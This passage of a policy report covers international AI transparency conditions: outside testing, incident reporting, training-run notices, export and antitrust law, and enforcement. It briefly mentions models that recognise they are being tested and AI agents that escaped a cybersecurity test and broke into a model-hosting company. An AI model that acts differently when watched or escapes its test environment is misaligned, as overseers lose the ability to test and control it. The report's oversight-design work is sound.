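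### What a second tester adds

Repeating a test with another tester catches mistakes, lenient scoring and results that depend on one laboratory's settings. Suppose each tester has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous failure. If they work independently, with different questions and methods, the chance that both miss it is 9%. If the second only reruns the first one's questions, the chance stays close to 30%, because both testers will miss any failure that those questions don't trigger. A rerun checks whether the first tester reported honestly, while new questions can reveal failures that the first set missed. A body with the resources for both should have the second tester rerun a small sample and spend the rest of its time on its own tests. Neither approach solves the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested, since it may recognise both testers.

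A developer can also hire several outside testers and publish only the most favorable result. If five testers each have a 20% chance of missing a problem, there is a 67% chance that at least one will miss it. The notice the developer files before training lists the planned tests, which makes selective publication easier to detect. The technical safety body should add any tests the developer commissioned later to that list, compare it with the published results, and ask for every missing report.

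## Protecting secrets and staying within the law

The details that let an inspector confirm a training run or an incident can also help a thief, a competitor or a foreign army. Some disclosures may break export or competition law, which could prevent a willing developer from meeting a transparency condition.

### What each measure could give away

| Measure | What it could expose | Who would gain |
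|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Unpatched flaws in the victim's or the developer's systems; what the developer's monitors miss; the fact that an army or intelligence agency uses the model | Hackers, foreign intelligence services, competitors |
| Outside testing | Model parameters; training methods; ways of drawing out dangerous abilities; the testers' own classified questions | Thieves, rival developers, anyone seeking a weapon |
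| Advance notice | Training schedules; amount of compute; cluster locations; military plans, if a state laboratory files | Competitors, saboteurs, foreign planners, anyone who trades the developer's shares |

These secrets need protection for different lengths of time. A launch date is worthless after the launch, and a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once its owners have patched it. A training method stays valuable until competitors discover it or find a better one. A cluster's location matters for as long as the building stands. Nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model's parameters. A drafter should therefore decide how long each item must stay secret, as well as who may see it.

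### Whether safety cooperation helps a rival

A country could make its rival's AI more powerful while trying to make it safer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares the problem to sharing permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) adds that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

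According to RAND, American experts already had a history of dealing with their Soviet counterparts, but the lack of such a history with China and Pakistan impeded sharing nuclear weapon locks with them. American policymakers also feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness, which could have increased the overall risk. Similarly, making an AI model somewhat safer might lead an army to put it into weapons or command systems that it would otherwise have kept AI out of.

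RAND acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. A lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, but many safety techniques make a model more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can teach it Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. A developer can use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

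China's researchers will probably discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND accepts this but argues that even a few months' lead could be important, especially if progress speeds up. This is fair, but withholding a technique may not protect a lead for long, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones.

Bucknall and colleagues look for topics on which rivals could work together at tolerable risk. They consider whether cooperation would advance everyone's AI capabilities, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. Research on verification and on shared protocols comes out better than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations:

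- Working out how to prove the amount of compute in a training run probably teaches nobody how to train a better model.
- Protocols, including a common definition of an incident, mostly write down what all sides already know.
- A partner could misuse shared computers to build harmful systems, or hide a backdoor in them.
- Evaluators need ways to draw out a model's best performance, and developers can use the same methods to improve their products. The instruction to "think step by step" serves both purposes.

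RAND also recommends less technical topics such as incident reporting, on which the United States might have something to learn. All three of China's AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting.

Neither work examines transparency conditions, which usually require developers to share less than joint research does. For example, a developer can report that its agents escaped from a test without explaining how it trained them. Both works' reasoning implies that incident reports carry the least risk of transferring capability and outside testing the most. Advance notice is also fairly safe, but verifying it may not be. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors who visit a data centre to confirm its compute may also learn about its security systems.

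### Ways to disclose less

Under tiered disclosure, each recipient gets only the information it needs. If each government that holds a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 6% with three recipients, 18% with ten and 45% with thirty. Limiting the most sensitive items to the home government and the testers therefore makes a leak much less likely. But countries in the lower tiers will resent the limits, and one of them may need a detail that the rules withhold.

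Members could instead file everything with a neutral custodian, an office that passes on only what the rules allow. This reduces the number of recipients from thirty to one, but a single break-in would expose every member's secrets. The custodian's staff may also have other loyalties. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A custodian would need staff from rival countries who check each other's work, and legal protection from the police and courts of its host country. It should also hold as little as possible, for example by deleting site details when a run ends.

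Testing inside the developer's secure site protects the parameters but may expose the testers' secrets. A government evaluator who asks whether a model can help with a biological weapon may reveal classified knowledge through the questions, which the developer's servers normally record. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of test environments that keep the questions private. These could use confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a program is using it. The developer's model could then answer the government's questions on a machine whose contents neither side can read. As with records kept by chips, a Chinese tester would often have to trust an American chipmaker.

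A body can also ask narrow questions without moving the underlying data. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory, allowed only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. In AI, a device could report only whether a run had passed 10^26 operations. But several such answers can be combined to reveal more. If a run used between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, seven yes-or-no questions about well-chosen thresholds would narrow the figure down to within about 4%, so the agreement should fix the list of questions in advance. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a partner that helps design the device could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

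Delayed publication suits information that only needs to stay secret for a limited time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Incident reports could follow the same rule, and an authority could publish most of a training notice once the model is on sale. Other developers with the same weakness remain exposed during the delay, so they need a confidential warning before publication.

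Removing names from incident reports protects developers from embarrassment but works poorly in such a small industry. If an anonymous report describes agents leaving a cybersecurity test and breaking into a company that hosts AI models, readers will know it is about OpenAI and Hugging Face. Without those details, engineers would learn little from it. Combining several similar incidents into one account preserves more of the lesson than removing the details. The authority should keep the names on file so that it can tell when a developer repeatedly has the same accident.

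There is support for building better sharing systems. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. It ranks sharing threat information and incident reports second in importance among ways to improve AI security, and confidential computing fourth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular may profit from the recommendations. The ranking is also about sharing among AI companies, other industries and government, which is much easier than sharing with a rival country.

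### American export controls

Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A British tester in a San Francisco office could therefore need a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, just before companies were due to comply.

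The government showed in June 2026 that it could restrict models anyway. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to ensure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells developers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish their users' nationality. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). A foreign institute in the middle of a test would have lost access for those 18 days, regardless of its agreement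 with Anthropic.

A newer rule affects where a shared test facility could be located. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to remote use, so that Chinese companies can't get around them by renting American chips in other countries (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that licence requirements now apply to advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. They also apply to advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some buyers with American headquarters. Singapore would otherwise be a good place for a neutral test centre, since it belongs to the International Network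 and has its own testing software. A centre there would now probably need a US licence to buy its chips, and might need another before Chinese developers could make much use of them.

Each government should therefore issue a standing export licence before its developers accept a testing condition. The licence would name the approved testers, the kinds of access they may have and the results they may take home. Members should also promise not to obstruct approved tests informally, because a licence alone can't prevent that. In September 2026 the White House delayed British testing just by asking, as Stan reported.

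### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Of the 40, 23 are AI technologies, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Chinese analysts told the newspaper that companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

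*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that the draft restricts a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. It also does not restrict ordinary use, including access through programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send questions to a model on the developer's servers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) confirms that the draft covers overseas deployment and excludes API access.

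For a foreign tester, the draft would probably work like this:

| What the tester wants to do | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Send questions to a Chinese model through its website or API | Not controlled |
| Download and examine a model with published parameters, such as Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Exempt |
| Run an unpublished model that meets one of the criteria on servers abroad | Restricted |
| Inspect such a model's parameters at the developer's site in China | Unclear; taking technical knowledge home might count as an export |
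| Borrow a Chinese AI tool for finding software flaws | Restricted |
| Examine a high-performance agent built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Prohibited |

The third row matters most because the models testers most need to see before release are likely to rank in the top ten and are not yet public. A Chinese developer could give foreigners the same access that customers get, but deeper access might require official permission. The restriction on tools for finding software flaws could also obstruct joint work on testing methods, since tests of a model's hacking ability may use the same technology.

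The controls treat similar models differently. 荣 reports that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt from the restrictions, but ERNIE 5.0 is not, because its weights are not public.

The rules are still a draft, though China has introduced a temporary requirement to register exports in advance. Governments negotiating with Beijing could ask for an exception for approved safety tests before the list becomes final. The exception would be easy to justify, because Washington would have to grant a similar one and neither side would be asking to keep the other's technology.

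### Competition law

Competition law forbids companies from agreeing to compete less, and knowing each other's plans can help them reach such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

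Much of the alleged coordination took place in public. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Publicly supporting an essay may not legally count as an agreement, but after reading the complaint, a cautious company lawyer will advise against joining anything that resembles an agreement.

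The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. A transparency condition is therefore legally safer if a government imposes it than if developers agree on it among themselves.

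None of the three measures requires a developer to train less, but they carry different legal risks. Incident reports are the least sensitive because they mostly describe past failures. Advance notices describe future plans, and if every developer knew that no competitor would start a large run before March, each could compete less hard until then. Notices should therefore go to governments and never to other developers. A joint promise to hold models back until outside testers finish could look like an agreement to delay products, so the law should set the testing period.

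American antitrust agencies used to consider exchanges of price and cost data in health care low-risk if a third party ran the exchange, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed, with none supplying more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023 because they thought it too permissive, but a body that publishes industry-wide statistics could treat its conditions as a minimum. Even these may be hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers.

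In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Each may be right about a different kind of work. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared safety information since 2025 without a waiver, but a joint limit on training would be much riskier legally.

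How well an antitrust waiver protects companies depends on who grants it. The Justice Department can state in advance that it does not intend to challenge an arrangement, but subscribers could still sue. Congress can also protect companies from private suits, as it did in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted exchanges of information on cyber threats from antitrust law. A similar exemption for AI could cover information about incidents, flaws and test methods, but not prices, customers or release dates. It would not bind European or other foreign regulators, so an international body would need comparable assurances from each of them.

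### Military systems

No major military power is likely to let foreigners test its military AI, and China's draft would ban the export of high-performance defence agents. The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If cooperation required countries to include such systems, those whose participation matters most would probably not take part.

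Armies and intelligence agencies often adapt commercial models, so a national security exemption should cover the adapted version and its use but not the original. Otherwise a company could avoid outside testing by selling its model to one military customer. If a developer claims that a whole training run is military, its government should have to confirm this.

Exempt chips also make verification incomplete. At the speeds used earlier, 32,000 of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations every 90 days without inspectors ever seeing it. Members could at least declare how many chips they have exempted, and perhaps agree on a maximum. The United States and Russia disclosed comparable numbers under the New START treaty. Until Russia suspended its participation in 2023, each told the other how many long-range missiles and bombers it had and where they were based, without having to reveal its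 war plans.

Incidents are harder to exempt, because an escaped military agent can damage a foreign hospital as easily as a civilian agent can. A government could tell the affected country which network addresses to block without saying which unit built the agent or why. Some governments would still stay silent, because a warning might amount to admitting espionage.

### Models that anyone can download

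Publishing a model's parameters removes most of the secrecy problem, though nobody can recall the copies afterward. Anyone can test the model at any access level, and both Chinese and American export rules generally don't restrict published technology.

Testing an open-weight model before publication is the last chance to prevent harm, so a testing condition should be at least as strict for open-weight models as for closed ones. Export law creates some incentive to publish, because a developer that wants foreigners to examine its model may find it easier to publish the parameters than to apply for a licence. If the condition also exempted published models from testing, it would reward developers for skipping the last test that could prevent harm.

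The developer of a closed model can see what happens on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model usually can't tell who is running it. The duty to report incidents involving open-weight models should therefore fall on companies that run them for many customers, and on cloud providers that learn of an incident. Someone who runs a copy at home for criminal purposes will not report anything, so victims' reports matter even more for open-weight models than for closed ones.

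Delayed publication also works less well for open-weight models. A tester who finds a way around a closed model's safeguards can wait for the developer to fix them before publishing the method. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but attackers will keep the old one. Testers should therefore say publicly that the safeguards fail, but give the exact method only to people who can defend against its use.

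Some capable models were public before any of these conditions existed, and no agreement can change that. Members can still test these models together and tell hospitals, banks and power companies which attacks to expect.

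## Phasing in the conditions and responding to breaches

Members of a technical safety body need a way to judge whether each is keeping its promises, and an agreed response when one breaks them. AI companies' voluntary safety promises have mostly lacked both.

### The record of voluntary promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations that develop advanced AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the think tank CFG, they agreed to publish risk assessments and safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy for finding and controlling the most severe risks of its models. The signatories also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework.

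*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, the relevant quotations and the reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

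| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

These scores rate companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a vague framework scores lower than a careless one with a well-written framework. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural because the field is much younger than the industries the criteria came from.

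Their findings about wording are more useful to a drafter. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development, so nobody can show that a company has broken its commitment. Several measure their risks relative to competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards together without any company breaking a commitment.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened theirs without a clear justification. Anthropic, the top scorer, has since dropped its best-known promise, according to CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*. It had promised never to train or deploy a model before showing that its safety measures were sufficient. A company has a commercial reason to drop a promise that its competitors haven't made, which is an argument for conditions that bind them all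 at once.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Declaration

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

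- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes it as formalising the industry's self-regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

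The outside auditor would be progress, since seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero even on internal audit. But the auditor reports to the company's board, so a foreign government would not learn what the audit found, or even whether it took place. A technical safety body could build on the accord by asking each company to file the auditor's name, the date of the last audit and the number of unresolved serious findings.

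CeSIA complained that the Paris Declaration lacks enforcement power a day after governments and companies signed it. Stanciuc points to one gap, the absence of shared risk limits. This matters to CeSIA, which helped organise a 2025 appeal for governments to agree on enforceable "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026.

A limit sets the point at which a developer should stop, and a penalty gives it a reason to. Transparency conditions can work without common risk limits because they regulate what a developer discloses, not how much risk it takes, but they need deadlines. In the text on Government.nl, the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations. This is one of their firmest promises, but they set no date, so a signatory that has published nothing by 2030 could still say that it intends to.

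### Tests for each duty

Each duty should therefore have a test that can be settled by checking a date, a count or a document. The deadlines below are those suggested earlier for each measure, plus a new one for admitting testers.

| Duty | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Report a loss of control | First notice within 72 hours of reasonable belief | Time of filing; logs and messages that show when staff connected the event to the model |
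| Finish the report | Final version within 60 days of resolution, with every field complete | The report |
| Give notice of a training run | Full notice 30 days before the start | Time of filing; cloud bills, power data or chip records that show when the run began |
| Admit testers | Agreed access within five working days, for the agreed number of weeks | The testers' own record, including each request the developer refused |
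| Warn other governments | Notice to affected members within 24 hours | Time of sending and of receipt |

Most of these need no judgement. However, judgement is needed to apply "reasonable belief" and to determine whether an event was an incident, so someone has to decide the doubtful cases.

The body's permanent staff should collect the evidence, a panel of three specialists should decide whether a member has broken a rule, and the members should vote on the response. The panel should exclude nationals of the accused country, of any country the incident harmed, and of any country whose developers compete with the developer in question. That last exclusion could rule out most of the people who understand frontier models, so the panel should be able to consult them without giving them a vote.

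The panel should send its draft finding and the evidence to the accused member before deciding, allow 14 days for a reply, or 48 hours if a model is still out of control, and publish the reply with the final finding. The accused member should not vote on its own penalty. The other members should decide by a two-thirds majority, because a unanimity rule would let one ally block any response.

Checks also raise false alarms. Suppose members file 200 declarations a year, ten of which hide something, and a check flags 80% of the dishonest ones and 10% of the honest ones. It will flag eight dishonest declarations and 19 honest ones, so about 70% of the flagged declarations will be honest. A flag therefore justifies questioning a member but is weak grounds for punishment.

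### Late, disputed or deliberately omitted

A report is late if the member files it after the deadline but before anyone asks for it. The harm is the delay, and the usual remedy is to find out where the report was held up.

In a disputed report, the member discloses the facts but denies that the rule covers them. OpenAI could have done this in California with the Hugging Face breach by sending the state a report and arguing that the law did not require one. The panel should decide whether the rule covers the incident, and its decision should apply to later cases without a penalty in the first one. Only members that report the facts before disputing the rule should get this protection. Otherwise, any member caught hiding an incident could claim that it had read the definition differently.

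An omission is deliberate if someone responsible for reporting knew the facts, had good reason to think the rule applied, and did not report them. Proof will usually come from the developer's logs and messages. If records that the developer was required to keep are missing, the panel should be free to infer that the omission was deliberate.

The panel also needs to establish whether the company or its government is at fault. If a company deceived its government, the government should investigate and fine the company, and the country should keep its benefits during that process. If the government does nothing for three months, the breach counts as the government's own.

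### North Korea and Syria

Two older inspectorates have had to act on serious breaches. One, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), received North Korea's first inventory of nuclear material in May 1992. The inventory included about 90 grams of plutonium that North Korea said it had separated in a single operation, but chemical analysis of inspectors' samples pointed to several operations over a number of years. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two further sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

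A 1994 deal with the United States offered North Korea fuel oil and new reactors if it froze its plutonium programme, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. North Korea expelled them in December 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Apart from a partial return between 2007 and 2009, the agency has had to monitor the programme from outside the country, largely through satellite images.

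The inspectors did excellent technical work, catching a false declaration from traces of material. Everything that depended on the Security Council failed. The bargain struck after the finding did more to keep inspectors in the country than the finding itself, but it also rewarded North Korea for a breach.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) handled Syria differently. In April 2020 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved and to resolve the gaps in its earlier declarations. Syria did not, and on 21 April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office.

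The other member states could not have expelled Syria, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids depriving a state of its membership. Syria therefore still had to declare its weapons and admit inspectors, although it often obstructed them. When its government fell in December 2024, the new authorities inherited those duties, and the OPCW could return without negotiating a new treaty. But suspending Syria's voting rights had not persuaded the old government to tell the truth, and the suspension came four years after the attacks. Open-weight AI models catch up with the frontier in four to seven months, so a technical safety body would need to decide on a suspension within weeks.

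### From questions to expulsion

| Response | When to use it | What it may cost the other members |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with seven days to answer | A date or figure does not match | Staff time |
| A required fix within 30 days, and a check that it works | A late report or a gap in monitoring | Inspectors' time |
| Loss of one benefit until the member complies | A deliberate omission, a refused tester or a missed fix | Some disclosures, if the member retaliates |
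| Suspension of votes and of all confidential material, with a review every six months | Repeated omissions or false records | Probably many disclosures |
| Expulsion | The member discloses nothing and leaks what others disclose | All remaining reports, notices and visits |

The body's staff should be able to ask questions and require fixes without a vote. If every step needed a vote, members would hesitate to start the process against a powerful country, and the delay would make the breach look tolerable. Taking away a benefit does need a vote, because it affects relations between governments.

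Where possible, the benefit a member loses should match the duty it broke, so a member that refuses testers would stop receiving test results. Urgent warnings should still go to everyone, including suspended members.

Suspending a member while keeping all its duties in force is nearly always better than expelling it. Expulsion punishes the country once and leaves the remaining members uninformed for as long as the country stays out. It also releases the country from its duties, which a government with something to hide may want. The hardest case is a member that leaks confidential material, but suspension also stops that member from receiving more. Drafters could follow the chemical weapons treaty and leave out expulsion.

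A body that admits companies directly loses less information by expelling a company than by expelling a country, because the company still has to report to its own government under national law. This is true only where such a law exists, so the body should check for one before expelling a company.

### Ways to phase in the duties

Members can start the duties at once and delay the penalties. The European Union did this with the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. This gave companies time to build reporting systems, but compliance that year was close to voluntary.

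Another approach is to start with a few countries and add others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lays out stages leading from present conditions to a full agreement. The United States and China would lead it and be the first members of its executive council. Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal between those two countries without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up, so other countries could delay joining only briefly.

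The final agreement would go far beyond transparency. It has the same compute thresholds for banning or approving training runs as the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, and it would restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant mechanisms built into them could later reduce the number of inspections.

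Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more hardware will spread and supply bottlenecks will loosen. A body that wants only transparency should therefore start its chip inventory in the first stage, even if no obligation depends on it yet.

But a government that expects the stages to end in a halt may refuse even the first one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up America's lead in AI and that the political will for it does not exist. A transparency body should state its limited aim in its founding text, so that members know that notice of a training run will not become a request for permission without a new agreement.

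### Which measure could come first

Incident reporting is the best condition to phase in first. California and the EU already require some incident reporting, the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for alerts, and a report of a failure reveals little about how to build a better model. The benefit would also be immediate, because AI agents have been breaking into other organisations' systems since summer 2026.

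One objection to starting with incident reporting is that a missing report is the hardest breach to prove. Late notice of a training run is much easier to prove, by comparing the date of the notice with the date the run began. A new body could therefore introduce the duty to report incidents first but gain its early enforcement experience with training notices, where a mistaken accusation is less likely. Outside red-teaming has to come last because it requires accredited testers, export licences and agreed methods.

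| Time from the start | Incidents | Training runs | Testing | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | Serious harm and loss of control | Quarterly schedules; chip inventory begins | Joint tests of open-weight models | Questions |
| Months 7–12 | Listed near misses as well | Full notice 30 days ahead | Home institute tests, with foreign observers | Required fixes |
| From month 13 | Same, with checks of developers' logs | Same, with spot checks at declared sites | Independent testers before release | Loss of benefits, then suspension |

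These dates should apply whether or not every member is ready, because otherwise the least willing member could delay every stage. A country that needs longer could ask for one six-month extension, but would go without the matching benefit until it catches up.

Even this schedule leaves a year before independent testing becomes compulsory, long enough for developers to release several new frontier models. Members with capable institutes should start testing without waiting for the others.

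### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would have four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
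- Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers are quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good, and that it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Incident reporting and outside testing are included. Advance notice of training runs is not, though openness about risks could cover it. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

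The G20's main attraction is that it includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration. But it works by consensus and has no permanent staff, inspectors or penalties. It could adopt a common definition of an incident, a report form and a timetable, and leave another body to judge compliance. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report in December 2026, lists American reservations, China's ambitions and a very tight schedule among the obstacles. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which would also be the natural fallback if the whole G20 can't agree.

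Britain also wants an international agreement before it introduces an AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids writing a national definition that the Compact might soon contradict. But it means asking other governments to accept duties that British law does not yet impose, and Britain's institute still can't compel a developer to hand over a model. A short law on incident reporting, with a clause that lets ministers adopt the Compact's definitions later, would strengthen Britain's position.

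### A late notice and a refused tester

Suppose a body has ten members and all the rules above are in force. One member, Norland, has a single frontier developer, which plans to start a 90-day training run on 1 March. The notice is due on 30 January but arrives on 20 February, three weeks late.

**Questions.** The staff ask Norland what happened. Its records show that the developer sent the notice to the government on 28 January, and that an official then held it for 23 days. The government therefore reported late, and the developer has done nothing wrong. The inquiry takes about ten days of staff time. The testers have lost 21 of the 120 days they had to prepare before training ends, and only nine days remain for questions before training begins.

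The staff require Norland to have the developer's notices copied to the body automatically. Nobody proposes to delay the run, because the rules require notice, not approval. The fix takes Norland very little effort, and a test message confirms that it works.

Training ends on 30 May. The testers arrive the next day and Norland turns them away, because one of them used to work for a foreign intelligence service. The rules allow a host to reject individuals, so this is not yet a breach. On 7 June the body offers two other teams, and a week later Norland refuses both without giving a reason.

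The panel sends Norland a draft finding on 21 June. Norland replies that its army uses the model. The panel answers that the military exemption covers the army's adapted version but not the original, and it finds a breach on 9 July. The right of reply has delayed the finding by two weeks, and the developer plans to release the model on 18 July.

The other nine members now have to choose a response. Norland sends them six incident reports and two training notices a year, or eight disclosures. Suppose they value a proper test of this model as highly as five disclosures, and their diplomats estimate how Norland would react:

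| Response | Chance that Norland admits testers | Chance that it stops disclosing | Expected result, in disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 0.1 × 5 − 0 = +0.5 |
| Loss of one benefit | 50% | 10% | 0.5 × 5 − 0.8 = +1.7 |
| Suspension | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 5 − 3.2 = −0.2 |
| Expulsion | 5% | 100% | 0.05 × 5 − 8 = −7.75 |

The percentages are guesses, but the choice doesn't depend much on the value of the test. Suspension would be better than withdrawing one benefit only if members valued the test at more than 24 disclosures. Doing nothing looks better than suspension, but the table leaves out how doing nothing would affect the other countries. Their developers also lose seven weeks to testing, and they would learn that they could refuse without penalty.

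**Loss of a benefit.** On 12 July the members vote seven to two to stop sending Norland their test results and to stop recognising its home institute's tests. Several members have laws that bar untested models from their markets, where the developer expected to earn $10 million a week. The developer still releases the model in Norland on 18 July, which the body has no power to prevent, and begins to press its own government to give way.

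On 26 July Norland admits one of the teams it had refused. The tests, repairs and rechecks take the usual seven weeks and end on 13 September. The members restore the benefit when they receive the report, not when Norland promises to cooperate. The eight-week delay abroad has cost the developer about $80 million. The members have kept all eight disclosures, but people in Norland have spent 57 days using a model that no outsider had finished testing.
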